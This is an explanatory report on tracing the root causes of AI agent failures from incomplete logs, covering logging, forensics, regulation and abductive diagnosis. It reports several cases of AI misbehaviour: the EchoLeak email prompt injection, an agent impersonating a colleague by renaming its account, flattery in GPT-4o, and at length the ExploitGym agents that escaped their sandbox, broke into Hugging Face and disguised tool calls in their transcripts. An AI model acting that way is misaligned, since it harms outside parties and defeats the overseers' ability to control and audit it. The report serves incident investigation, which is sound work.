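# Finding the Root Cause of Unexpected AI Behaviour from Incomplete Logs

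## What it means to explain an AI failure from a partial record

Root cause analysis means working back from an unwanted event to its causes. Engineers developed it for machinery, power plants and aircraft, and now also apply it to AI systems, whose behaviour can surprise even their builders. The investigator usually works afterwards from stored records, which seldom cover everything that happened. Explaining the failure therefore requires inferring the missing events and deciding which events, recorded or inferred, count as its causes.

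Much of the difficulty concerns AI agents. An agent uses a model, today usually a language model, to act through tools over many steps. It takes a request, calls a search engine or a payment service, reads the result and picks its next action. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, stress that an agent is more than its model. Ordinary program code, called scaffolding, assembles the model's input and passes its outputs to the tools. If the scaffolding drops some of the error messages from a test, the model may look incompetent for leaving a bug in place when it never received those messages.

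An incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour caused, or could have caused, harm that its operators did not intend. (The OECD uses "incident" only for events that lead to actual harm and calls near misses "hazards".) A log is any stored record of what a system did, complete or not. A trace is the part of the log that lists, in order, the steps of one run of an agent. An unrecorded event is something that happened between two logged events and left no entry. An explanation is a set of proposed unrecorded events that, together with the log, accounts for the outcome.

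Several explanations can fit the same record. EchoLeak, which researchers reported in 2025, was a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot's language model give away private data without the user doing anything. Public advisories describe the attack but, as Ezell and colleagues note, omit the details that would pinpoint why Copilot complied. The model may have failed to distinguish the attacker's commands from the user's, or distinguished them and obeyed anyway. These two faults probably need different repairs, and finding out which one occurred would require the email itself, the intermediate prompts and the model's written reasoning.

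### A refund on the wrong order

In a hypothetical case, an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds, and a staff member tells it to refund order A. The log shows that instruction, then a confirmation from the payment service that order B was refunded, then a failed check from a routine that compares the refunded order with the requested one. The log has no entries between the instruction and the payment, when the agent looked up the order and chose an order number.

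Four explanations are on the table. Each would be enough, if true, to produce this log.

| Explanation | Supposed unrecorded events | Prior probability |
|---|---|---|
| Memory fault | The agent's memory store returned the wrong order number | 0.02 |
| Misleading document | A document that the agent retrieved named order B | 0.01 |
| Misreading | The model misread a correct reference | 0.005 |
| Stale copy | Staff had renumbered the orders that morning | 0.30 |
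| | The agent's cached copy of the order list had not refreshed | 0.20 |

A prior probability is the chance of the event on a run of this kind, before anyone looks at this particular log. The events are independent, meaning that one happening does not change the chance of another. Investigators can rarely assume this so freely in practice, because real components share machines and maintenance schedules. The stale-copy explanation requires both that the list was renumbered and that the agent's local copy was not updated, since neither does harm alone.

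### Four separate questions

Someone who asks why the refund went wrong may want to know any of four things. The first is which events filled the gap. The second is the origin, the event that introduced the fault, as distinct from its first visible sign. The third is why the system was prone to respond as it did. For example, if a stray document mentioned order B, why did the model follow the document instead of its instructions? The fourth is what to change, which may be all they want to know.

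The origin of a failure can be hard to find even with a long and detailed log. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent, which was logged into the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The waiting is the visible sign of the failure, but Wang and colleagues place the origin at the decision to rename an account when the agent could have searched the staff directory. They had to use judgement to pick that decision out of the log's 201 events.

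This distance seems to be typical. Across 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, Wang and colleagues estimated that the median origin of the failure was 18 per cent of the way through the run, and that the median gap between the origin and the visible failure was two-thirds of the run. A separate instance of Anthropic's Claude annotated each run and rated its confidence as high in only 38 cases, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

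To explain why a system was prone to act as it did, investigators have to look at its training and design, which precede the run. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model and found that it had become excessively flattering. OpenAI said, in an account quoted by Ezell and colleagues, that several changes to training had each looked beneficial but may together have tipped the model toward flattery. Even a perfect record of every flattering conversation would not have shown whether that explanation was right.

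Investigators can sometimes work out what to change before they know the cause. The shop's check compares the two orders after the shop has paid the refund. Running the same comparison before payment would have stopped the refund under all four explanations, so the shop can make that fix without learning which one is true.

### What people mean by "root cause"

The phrase "root cause" conflates these questions. *SearchAuditor* (2026), a study of agents that carry out long searches, defines it as the "most direct, earliest failure-establishing error" and assigns exactly one to each trace. *ACCORD* (2026), another study of language agents, bases the root cause on what annotators would repair. They could attach several error labels to a run, then chose as primary the one they would fix if they could fix only one. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), when several agents had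 erred, annotators named the one that made the most serious mistake, then chose a single decisive step by that agent.

Industrial safety has its own usage of "root cause", which has shifted over time. A 1993 US Department of Energy (DOE) standard defined root causes as fundamental causes that, if corrected, prevent the event from recurring. DOE's *Causal Analysis* (2024) sets a broader purpose, which is to identify all the causes of an occurrence, both individual and organizational, to correct deficiencies and make a repeat less likely.

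If the stale-copy explanation of the refund is true, the earliest error is the missed refresh, since renumbering orders is legitimate. The best single repair may be to run the check before the payment. To keep the fault from recurring elsewhere, the shop may need a rule that nobody renumbers orders without refreshing every copy of the list. Each of these could reasonably be called the root cause, but only the missed refresh is part of what happened that day, because the early check and the rule are precautions that nobody had put in place.

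The choice of definition also changes results on real data. Of the 95 runs that Wang and colleagues studied, 88 already had a human label for the decisive step, which they take to be the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. In 37 of those 88, the origin came before that step. An investigator who read both labels as "the root cause" would conclude that the annotators disagreed, when much of the difference comes from the definitions.

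### One cause or several conditions

Naming a single cause has practical advantages. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a run that starts from an incorrect plan, edits the wrong module, runs a test from the wrong directory and then misinterprets the result. If the plan sent all the later work to the wrong module, fixing the other three defects would achieve little. Counting every defect would also give long runs too much weight, because an agent that continues after success has become unlikely keeps making errors. Jarmak therefore counts one "first upstream failure" per run and lets annotators add further tags where the causes are mixed. This counting rule doesn't imply that failures have only one cause.

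An explanation can go wrong when annotators have to blame an agent. The guidelines for *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* required annotators to choose one agent even if none had made an obvious mistake. Wang and colleagues later searched the paper's raw logs and found that in 26 of the 58 hand-crafted runs, the model provider's content filter had cut off the agent in charge. The surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. For most of those runs, the human label names a different agent. That agent may well have made a real mistake earlier, but the label cannot record the crash.

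Systems safety is a branch of engineering that studies accidents in complex organizations and machinery. Its best-known advocate, Nancy Leveson of MIT, treats safety as a problem of control. A system has to stay within certain limits, and a loss occurs when interactions among its parts, including people and managers, push it outside those limits. By contrast, the older approach described in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) treats an accident as a chain of failures and tries to break the chain.

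Her main example is the 2014 explosion at the Shell Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with ethylbenzene, which everyone believed could not react with the catalyst. Earlier tests had shown no reaction, but the catalyst's composition had changed over the years and nobody had repeated the tests. The ethylbenzene did react, and gas built up. An automatic system then closed a line to keep liquid out of the flare, where the plant burned off waste gas. Closing the line also trapped the gas, and the pressure rose until the reactor burst. According to Leveson, every protective device had worked as designed.

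She sorts the causes of such a loss into three levels. The lowest level is the events. The middle level is the conditions that directly produced them, such as a design flaw or an operator who misses an alarm. The top level is the systemic factors that let those conditions arise, such as poor management of change or pressure to keep production going. The top level matters most for prevention, because the same weakness can contribute to many different accidents. *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, a set of lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, calls stopping too soon "root cause seduction". Assuming that there is a root cause gives investigators an illusion of control. They focus on the operator or the broken part, and the same accident happens again.

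*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies this argument to AI. It argues that a model's benchmark score is a property of one component, and that accidents can happen when no component has failed. The stale-copy explanation of the refund is an example. Renumbering was allowed, the copy may have been refreshing on its normal schedule, and the harm came from the combination. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends investigating AI incidents with CAST, the accident-analysis method that Leveson built on her model, because developers who have already mapped how people and software control a system can reuse the map after something goes wrong.

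The systems view also has drawbacks. It gives investigators no obvious point at which to stop looking, which is one reason DOE tells them to match their effort to the seriousness of the event. Leveson acknowledges that very few scientific studies have compared her method of hazard analysis with its main rival in the process industry. She also presents her model as an extension of the failure chain that still includes component failures, so the two views are closer than they can seem. Looking for a single origin makes sense within one run, but it is a poor guide to what an organization should change, especially when every part worked as intended.

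The wider view also requires evidence that a trace will almost never contain. When Leveson reanalysed the Moerdijk explosion, she could only guess at some of management's reasons, because the original investigators had not asked the decision-makers about them. Investigators' idea of what counts as a cause affects what evidence they collect, and it may be too late to collect the rest afterwards.

### The order of an investigation

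An investigation therefore begins with the record. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes a hypothetical financial assistant that starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm that deployed it, the company that supplied the model and an outside regulator each investigate with access to different evidence. The supplier traces the behaviour, with high confidence, to poisoned training examples. The regulator, who sees only inputs and outputs, cannot tell whether the fault is in the model or in what the model was given. What an investigator can conclude also depends on the available evidence in the refund case, where the memory store may have a log that the shop has not yet requested.

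The next step is to consider candidate explanations. Jarmak advises ruling out the test equipment and the environment before blaming an agent, because a broken dependency or a badly written test can make a correct action look wrong. In the refund case, the check might have been faulty, although the payment service's entry for order B is evidence against that.

The investigator then ranks the candidates to decide where to look first. Jarmak calls this triage and separates it from the verdict. An automated method that is often wrong can still save time by suggesting where to look, but the investigator should not report its suggestion as the finding.

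After ranking the suspected steps, an investigator can apply Jarmak's test to each one. The investigator asks whether the later failure could still have happened by the observed path if that step had been correct and everything before it had stayed the same. If it clearly could not have, the step is a plausible cause. If it could have, the step is probably a symptom, or the trace holds too little information to decide.

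An explanation of a failure has to identify which state changed, which action changed it, which later components relied on it and what exposed the damage. Jarmak describes a planner that chooses an obsolete interface, a worker that correctly builds to it and a verifier that detects the resulting failure but does not cause it. The planner is the first suspect if it had access to the current interface, but if an index gave it out-of-date documentation, the fault may lie with the index instead. Choosing between these explanations requires a trace that records what each step received and what each was supposed to check. Without one, Jarmak advises leaving the cause unresolved.

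## What gets recorded, who holds it and how gaps arise

An AI agent's log is usually several records, written by different programs and kept by different companies. In the refund case, the payment service logged the payment and the shop's check logged the mismatch, but neither logged what the agent had read before it chose an order number. The shop could have saved that text, because its scaffolding assembled it. The model provider received the same text and may still have it, but the payment service never received it.

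### The layers of a record

The context layer, which is everything the model received before it acted, would help most in investigating the refund. It includes the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, earlier exchanges, and any documents or tool results that the scaffolding inserted. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank the assembled context as the second most perishable evidence in an AI system, after the contents of the chip's memory. Unless it is logged at the time, it is usually lost when the request ends.

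Investigators also need to know which model ran and with what settings. One product name can cover several versions, and a setting such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, can change how it responds to the same input. The provider knows the exact version and settings, but its customers may see only a version label. The provider may also update or retire the model before anyone investigates, so outsiders end up testing a different system from the one that failed. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped link between a piece of behaviour and the exact model and configuration that produced it.

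The provider is also the first to hold the model's stated reasoning, and may pass on all of it, a summary or nothing. How far to trust that reasoning is a separate problem. Tool calls leave records in the deployer's scaffolding and with whoever runs the tool. Memory and document stores last longer than the context, but their contents keep changing. If the shop's staff notice the wrong refund and refresh the agent's order list before copying it, they destroy the best evidence for the stale-copy explanation.

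The state of outside systems is the easiest layer to forget. Ezell and colleagues recommend recording a tool's state before, during and after the agent uses it, including details such as the contents of a shopping cart. In their example, an agent works through a web browser and logs screenshots of each page. The screenshots may not show that the user accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session, which might be visible only in the user's account settings.

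| Layer | Who usually holds it | How it gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Deployer and model provider | Nobody saves the assembled text, or the storage period runs out |
| Model version and settings | Model provider | The provider updates or retires the model |
| Stated reasoning | Model provider, sometimes the deployer | The provider withholds it, or the log keeps only final outputs |
| Tool calls and results | Deployer and tool operator | The log omits the arguments or the returned data |
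| Memory and document stores | Deployer | Later changes overwrite the contents |
| Outside systems | Their operators and users | Nobody takes a copy at the time |

### How entries go missing

The simplest gap comes from logging only outputs. A log of the agent's final actions would contain the refund on order B but nothing to distinguish the four explanations. Slightly more detailed logs can mislead in less obvious ways. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that looks up customer records and then sends an email. The log contains both actions but omits that a policy check blocked the agent's first draft, that the agent rewrote the message, and that a person approved the second version. Without those entries, an auditor cannot tell an ordinary email from a retry that got around the policy.

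The auditor also can't treat a missing entry as evidence that nothing happened. A missing approval entry may mean that nobody approved the email, or that the software doesn't log approvals. Nian and colleagues suggest that explicit markers for the start and end of each phase might distinguish the two cases, but they consider the problem unsolved.

They also prove that a rule cannot be checked if it depends on a field that is missing from every log entry that could bear on it. For example, if the rule is "this tool requires prior approval from the user" and none of those entries has a field for approval, the verdict is "undecidable" rather than "complied" or "violated". Logging more events in the same format will not change that.

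A long trace can look sufficient even when it lacks necessary evidence. In *DEMM-Bench*, Solozobov (2026) built 64 synthetic cases, many with deliberately damaged records, and tested several crude methods of judging them. One method accepted any case that had a trace, and its verdicts overstated what the records supported in 75 per cent of the cases. Solozobov chose both the damage and the rules for the right answers, so the figure illustrates the mistake but doesn't measure how often it happens in real systems.

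Some gaps are deliberate, because logs hold names, addresses and trade secrets. Companies redact logs before sharing them and delete them on a schedule. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements to store nothing unless the law required it. A 30-day log would already have been deleted if a customer complained about the refund six weeks later.

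Other gaps appear when information moves from one system to another. If somebody pastes an agent's answer into a support ticket, the ticket may show the text without recording which agent wrote it, when and from what information. When one vendor's agent hands work to another's, each vendor may hold only part of the trace. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that delegates a task to a second agent, whose add-on then calls an outside service. If the log contains only that last call, the second agent looks responsible for a task it did not start.

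A model can take in only a limited amount of text. When a long-running agent's history approaches that limit, the scaffolding may replace the older part with a summary, often written by the model itself. Engineers call this context compaction. Suppose the refund agent had handled forty orders that morning, and the summary mentioned a refund for a damaged lamp but left out the order number. The full history, if the shop kept it, would still contain order A's number. An investigator who read only that history might blame the model for misreading a number it no longer had. To avoid this, the log has to keep the original history, the summary, and a record of when the summary replaced the older text.

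### The crash record in Benavides v. Tesla

Sometimes a record survives but the people who need it cannot get it. In April 2019 a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on ran through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo. Within minutes the car sent a "collision snapshot" of video and sensor data to Tesla's servers and deleted its own copy.

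Tesla told the plaintiffs for years that it could not find the snapshot. A specialist working for the plaintiffs eventually recovered the data from the car's Autopilot computer, and Tesla turned out to have received the upload. Tesla's lawyers said the company had mishandled the data but had not meant to hide it. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for the crash and awarded about $243 million against it.

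Deleting a file often removes only the pointer to it at first, so a specialist can sometimes recover the contents before anything overwrites them. This is unlikely to help when the model runs in someone else's data centre. The shop in the refund case has no storage hardware to examine, and if the provider says it kept nothing, the shop has little way to check.

### Which records test which causes

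Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes of an agent incident into three groups and match each with the information that could confirm it or rule it out. Investigators can use this to decide what to ask for.

System factors are features of the agent that stay the same from one use to the next, such as its training data and feedback, learning methods, system prompt and scaffolding. In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. As with GPT-4o's flattery, the conversations alone would not have revealed the cause. To test for system factors, investigators use the system prompt, the scaffolding's logs, technical documentation and a log of recent changes.

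Contextual factors are the task, tools and information available on a particular occasion. Ezell and colleagues imagine a support agent that normally looks up a customer's order history before giving advice. On a busy day, the order service limits the number of requests, the lookup fails, and the agent gives generic advice. The evidence for these factors is the user's request, the outside material the agent retrieved, and details of the tools, including their errors.

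An agent makes a cognitive error when it overlooks an input, misunderstands it, chooses badly between courses of action, or carries out a sound choice incorrectly. Ezell and colleagues use these terms for visible flaws in behaviour and do not assume that the agent thinks as a person does. A coding agent that adds payments to a website might overlook an existing component and build a duplicate. It might also misunderstand what a subscription is and leave out the code for recurring bills, or decide to build its own card form when a safer one was available.

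Their table of evidence lists three parts of an activity log as relevant to all three groups: the model's reasoning, its responses and actions, and details such as timestamps. The table does not list retrieved documents as evidence of cognitive error, which seems too narrow. An investigator needs to see the document to tell whether the refund agent misread an accurate one or correctly read a misleading one.

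Few outsiders could currently run these tests. Public databases of AI incidents rely on news stories and voluntary reports, which rarely include logs. Ezell and colleagues propose that incident reports include redacted logs and that developers keep the complete versions for investigators who request them. They also want developers to keep logs longer for agents that handle money or use people's accounts, even before anything has gone wrong. But developers have little incentive to share what they find.

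### What access allows

Dehghantanha and Homayoun base their account of AI forensics on the same inequality in access. They divide an investigation into collecting, preserving, analysing and reporting on evidence, and ask what an investigator can do in each phase at three levels of access. White-box access covers the model's internals and training data. Grey-box access covers a deployed system's logs, prompts, document stores and tool records, but not the model. Black-box access covers only inputs, outputs and timing.

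In the hypothetical case of the financial assistant that promotes a fraudulent product, the firm that deployed it has grey-box access. The firm suspects a corrupted entry in the document store, but when it replays that entry against the parts of the system it controls, the entry alone does not reproduce the behaviour. The firm also confirms that the policy checks ran as configured. These two results make it more credible that the model is at fault but do not prove it, and the firm reports medium confidence. The regulator, working from transcripts and a version label, learns partway through its investigation that the supplier has already updated the model.

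Evidence about the moment of failure, such as the context, is lost soonest, so whoever discovers the harm can use it only if someone had already arranged to capture it. Model weights and training data last for years, but the developer usually holds them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise investigators to start with the most perishable evidence they can reach, even if something more informative might turn up later. They present their workflow as a first attempt, and nobody has yet evaluated it across a set of real investigations.

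### Gaps in the record of the Hugging Face intrusion

An incident in July 2026 produced many of these gaps at once. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into software. The agents ran in supposedly isolated environments but found a way to exchange messages through Artifactory, the internal service that supplied them with software packages. From there they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

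For a week, OpenAI and Hugging Face each held only part of the evidence. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system but did not identify its owner. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. According to OpenAI's technical report, an alert about OpenAI's own infrastructure followed on 19 July. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with a third company. This connected the two investigations, because Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response and had also seen the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory service.

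The volume of activity was another obstacle. Hugging Face used an AI-assisted process to reconstruct about 17,600 actions by the intruder. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes the company as calling manual reconstruction "impractical", and concludes that companies cannot see enough of what agents do. Events at OpenAI suggest that companies may also fail to act on the warnings they do record. On 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents using Artifactory as a message board. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop, and OpenAI did not act on the warning.

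The most detailed account of the gaps is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to work at OpenAI for six days. They received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and a copy of the main message board. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the action times within the available time and computing power, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 tool calls whose exact times OpenAI retrieved.

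Most of the transcripts were also missing some activity, partly because the agents' software containers had reset. The second record, the board, gave the investigators a much better idea of how much was missing. They drew 100 messages from it at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From the share they could trace, they estimated that the transcripts covered a bit over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.

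Some evidence disappeared because people were trying to contain the damage. OpenAI told METR that switching to a fresh copy of Artifactory on 6 July erased the messages on an earlier board. But OpenAI also wrote in its own report that it had preserved the old deployment's storage, so some of that material may survive. After the intrusion, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model involved, which was a sensible precaution but meant that METR could not question the model.

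The agents had also disguised a tool call in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts, so the transcript showed a different command from the one that ran. The cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot. METR saw no successful deletion of transcripts or messages, but it could not rule out either, because agents had administrator access to the cluster that ran Artifactory by 19 July and OpenAI copied the board only after that.

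Readers of the published account see less evidence than METR did. OpenAI limited it to thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with over a hundred in METR's private report to the company, and removed some figures. METR stated that, except where noted in the text, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

### Recovering from missing logs

When part of a log is missing, the surviving output may still hold some information about which agent produced it. Nian and colleagues tested a method called implicit execution tracing, which slightly shifts each agent's word choice according to a secret key as it writes. Nobody would notice the shift in a single sentence, but a program with the keys can estimate from the finished text which agent wrote each stretch and where one handed over to the next.

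With groups of four to six agents, the method assigned 82 to 87 per cent of tokens (words or pieces of words) to the right agent. In a harder test, which removed all the agents' identifiers, its score fell to 21 to 24 per cent, while the methods it was compared with scored 0 to 4 per cent. A random guess among four agents would be right a quarter of the time, so how useful this result is depends on how the test was scored.

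The method works only if the keys were in use before the incident. It recovers only authorship and order, not what a tool returned or whether a person gave approval. Nian and colleagues say it is no substitute for good logs.

They also use a scan of six well-known open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, to argue that most agent software is not ready for auditing. The automated scan found 617 security problems, 269 of them critical. Nearly two-thirds involved tools that accepted input from the model without checking it. The scan did not measure how complete each project's logs were. Its findings relate to logging only indirectly, because a tool's records are hard to trust if outsiders can make it run arbitrary commands.

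### Run recorders and tamper-evident logs

Many developers start with OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. Its basic unit is the span, a timed entry for one operation, such as a call to a model or a database. Nested spans form a trace. A set of conventions for generative AI gives standard names to details such as the model and the number of tokens. The conventions make the text of prompts and replies optional because it may be sensitive, so a system can follow the standard and still not record what the agent read.

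A run recorder is meant to keep enough of a run for someone to examine it later. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an open-source recorder that captures what passes between the agent and outside services and stores each run as a folder of ordinary files. It then digitally signs and timestamps the run and enters it in an append-only log. Seyedkazemi Ardebili argues that OpenTelemetry's AI conventions provide neither these safeguards nor a way to replay a run.

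Tamper-evident logs depend on hashes. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a piece of data, and almost any change to the data produces a different string. In a hash chain, each entry's hash covers both the entry and the hash before it:

h₁ = H(e₁), and hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁) for every later entry,

where eᵢ is the i-th entry and H is the hash function. If somebody edits the fifth entry, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it. A person who controls the whole log could recompute them all, so stronger systems also sign the entries with a secret key. Outsiders can then check the signatures without trusting the company that kept the log, provided the key itself is safe.

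None of this makes an entry true. If an agent disguises a command before it reaches the recorder, as agents did in the Hugging Face incident, the chain will protect the false entry. A signed record can also have gaps. By default, NovaFabric lets the agent continue if the recorder fails, since few companies would let a logging fault stop their service. For an action such as a large payment, it may be better to stop the agent.

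Logging tool calls adds little delay. Nian and colleagues cite a system that checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed, chained record of it. Across 1,000 calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, whereas a model typically takes one to thirty seconds to respond. Storing and reading the records takes more resources. Many of the transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation ran to millions of tokens, and METR used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits to analyse them with AI agents, which it described as often unreliable.

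The privacy risk of keeping logs is harder to quantify. A log complete enough to establish what happened to order A also contains the customer's name, purchases and messages, and anyone who breaks into it gets all of them. Redacting the log protects the customer but may remove a field that an investigator needs. As a compromise, Ezell and colleagues propose keeping complete logs for a limited time and extending that period when an investigation begins, which works only if somebody notices the problem before the period ends.

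### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes some of this a legal requirement, mainly for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. An agent that issues refunds would probably fall outside that class. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 18 requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years.

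Article 73 requires a provider to report a serious incident as soon as it has established a causal link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must also investigate the incident. Before informing the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

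Most of this is not yet in force. Amendments in 2026 postponed the high-risk rules. Solozobov gives the current planning dates as 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 73 also applies only to high-risk systems, so it probably has little practical effect before those dates.

Under separate rules that have applied since August 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must document serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Under a draft of the accompanying code of practice, they would describe the chain of events and give a root cause analysis. Ezell and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that the EU had not yet explained how to do that analysis or what information to base it on.

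## Inferring the events that were not recorded

The four explanations of the wrong refund came from asking which events would have led to the entries in the log. Logicians call this abduction. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce coined the term to distinguish this reasoning from deduction, which works out what follows from premises, and from induction, which draws general rules from examples.

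The textbook section *Abduction* defines an explanation in terms of three things. T is a set of rules describing how the system works, A is the set of assumptions an investigator is willing to make, and g is the observation. An explanation of g is a set H of assumptions from A that meets two conditions:

T ∪ H ⊨ g, and T ∪ H ⊭ false.

The first condition requires the rules and the assumptions together to imply the observation. The second requires them not to contradict each other, because a contradiction implies every statement. An explanation is minimal if no smaller part of it is also an explanation.

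Suppose tampering or fire sets off an alarm, and fire also produces smoke. If the alarm rings, the two minimal explanations are tampering and fire. If there is also smoke, the only minimal explanation is fire. Somebody may still have tampered with the alarm, but fire alone explains both the alarm and the smoke.

### The refund as a search

To apply the definition, the shop has to write down its rules:

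- The agent picks order B if the memory store returned B's number.
- The agent picks order B if a document it retrieved named B.
- The agent picks order B if the model misread a correct reference.
- The agent picks order B if staff had renumbered the orders and the cached copy had not refreshed.
- If the agent picks order B after an instruction to refund A, the payment service logs a refund of B and the check fails.

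The instruction is in the log, so it counts as known. Each of the other five events can be assumed or not, which gives 2⁵ = 32 possible sets. Three of these don't account for the refund: the empty set, the renumbering alone and the missed refresh alone. The other 29 do, but 25 of them include an unnecessary event. For example, a memory fault plus a missed refresh accounts for the refund, but so does the memory fault alone. The remaining four sets are minimal, and they are the four explanations the shop started with. With hundreds of possible events there would be too many sets to list, so practical programs search for the minimal ones directly.

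### Implying the outcome or merely allowing it

The rule about misreading seems too specific, because a model that misreads a reference might pick order C or D instead of B. If the rule were only that a misreading leads the model to pick some wrong order, a misreading would be consistent with the refund of B but would not imply it.

In *Formulating diagnostic problem solving using an action language with narratives and sensing*, Baral, McIlraith and Son explain that a supposed sequence of events may fail to imply what investigators saw, either because nobody knows the full starting state or because some events have more than one possible outcome. Their basic definition of a diagnosis therefore requires only that it be consistent with the observations, and they define a stricter kind that must imply them.

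Consistency-based diagnosis meets the weaker standard and requires less knowledge. Investigators describe only how the parts behave when they work, then find which of them cannot all have been working. The shop could use it to show that something went wrong in the memory store, the documents, the order list or the model's reading. To explain how a memory fault produced order B in particular, the shop would also need rules for faulty behaviour. According to *Abduction*, abductive diagnosis requires more detailed modelling than consistency-based diagnosis but gives more detailed answers.

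### Explaining a change over time

Early AI research on diagnosis dealt mostly with circuits and similar devices, and tried to identify which components were broken at a given moment. McIlraith, in *Incorporating Action into Diagnostic Problem Solving*, also asked what had happened. Knowing this can affect the repair, because if a television stopped working after somebody dropped it, several of its parts may be broken.

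McIlraith uses the situation calculus, a logic for describing how actions change the world. For each fact that can change, a rule lists the events that make it true and the events that make it false. The fact stays the same unless one of these events occurs. An explanatory diagnosis is a sequence of events after which the observation holds, where each event was possible when it occurred.

McIlraith's example is a flashlight that is switched on, with its battery, bulb and connection all working, and then goes dark. Five single events could explain this: somebody turned it off, opened it, dropped it, soaked it in water or crushed the bulb. A program can read all five directly from the rules. There are also infinitely many longer explanations, such as turning it off, on and off again. She points out that finding an explanation is the same problem as making a plan, with the observed state as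 the goal, so planning software can do the search.

Her flashlight example gives no history beyond the starting state, but investigators usually know some of what happened after it. Baral and colleagues call the rules together with such a partial history a narrative. In their main example, John turns on his lamp in the morning, reads the paper and turns the lamp off. That evening he flips the switch and the lamp stays dark. In the simplified version, only the bulb can break, and the only history that fits is that it broke after John turned the lamp off and before he tried it again.

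That conclusion relies on the record of John flipping the switch in the evening being a complete account of what occurred between two points. It rules out any other event in that interval, so the bulb cannot have broken between the flip and the darkness. Most log entries show only that an event occurred at a certain point, so other events may have occurred between them.

In the full story, John considers several possible causes and looks for evidence. The bathroom light is dead too, but an electric clock still works, so at least part of the house has power. He then finds a blown fuse. Baral and colleagues distinguish sensing actions, which reveal facts, from actions that change the world. They define a diagnostic plan as one that is certain to narrow the list of candidate explanations. Requesting the memory store's log is a sensing action for the shop. If that log shows the store returned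 the correct number, three explanations remain.

### Surprises and failed predictions

Sometimes the record contains no events, only facts that somebody checked at certain times. In *Reasoning about unpredicted change and explicit time*, Dupin de Saint-Cyr and Lang call an unpredicted change in one of these facts a surprise and attach it to a time interval. In their example, somebody learns at 6:00 that the cat Albert is asleep indoors, and at 6:15 that the cat Bart is too. At 6:20 a cat is walking in the garden, too far away to recognize, so either Albert left between 6:00 and 6:20 or Bart left between 6:15 and 6:20.

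Their method assumes at first that every fact persists from one observation to the next. If this contradicts the record, it withdraws as few of those assumptions as it can. A second example has three facts, a, b and c:

| Time | Observation |
|---|---|
| 0 | a is true |
| 5 | a or c is true |
| 10 | b is true |
| 15 | a and b are not both true |
| 20 | c is false |

If nothing had changed, a and b would both be true at time 15. There are three minimal ways to remove the contradiction. Fact a may have changed between times 5 and 15, or b may have changed between 10 and 15. Alternatively, a may have changed between 0 and 5, in which case c must have been true at time 5 and changed by time 20. This last explanation needs two surprises but is still minimal, because neither is enough alone. The stale-copy explanation of the refund has the same form. Using intervals also keeps the list short, because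 these three explanations cover 90 separate histories that differ only in the exact times.

An investigator may also have to reject the assumption that an event happened, even if everyone shared it. In 2005 the operators of NASA's Mars rover Opportunity noticed that it was moving less than expected, and concluded that it was stuck in loose soil they could not see. *DISCOVERHISTORY* (Molineaux, Kuter and Klenk, 2012) automates this kind of reasoning for a planning agent whose predictions have failed.

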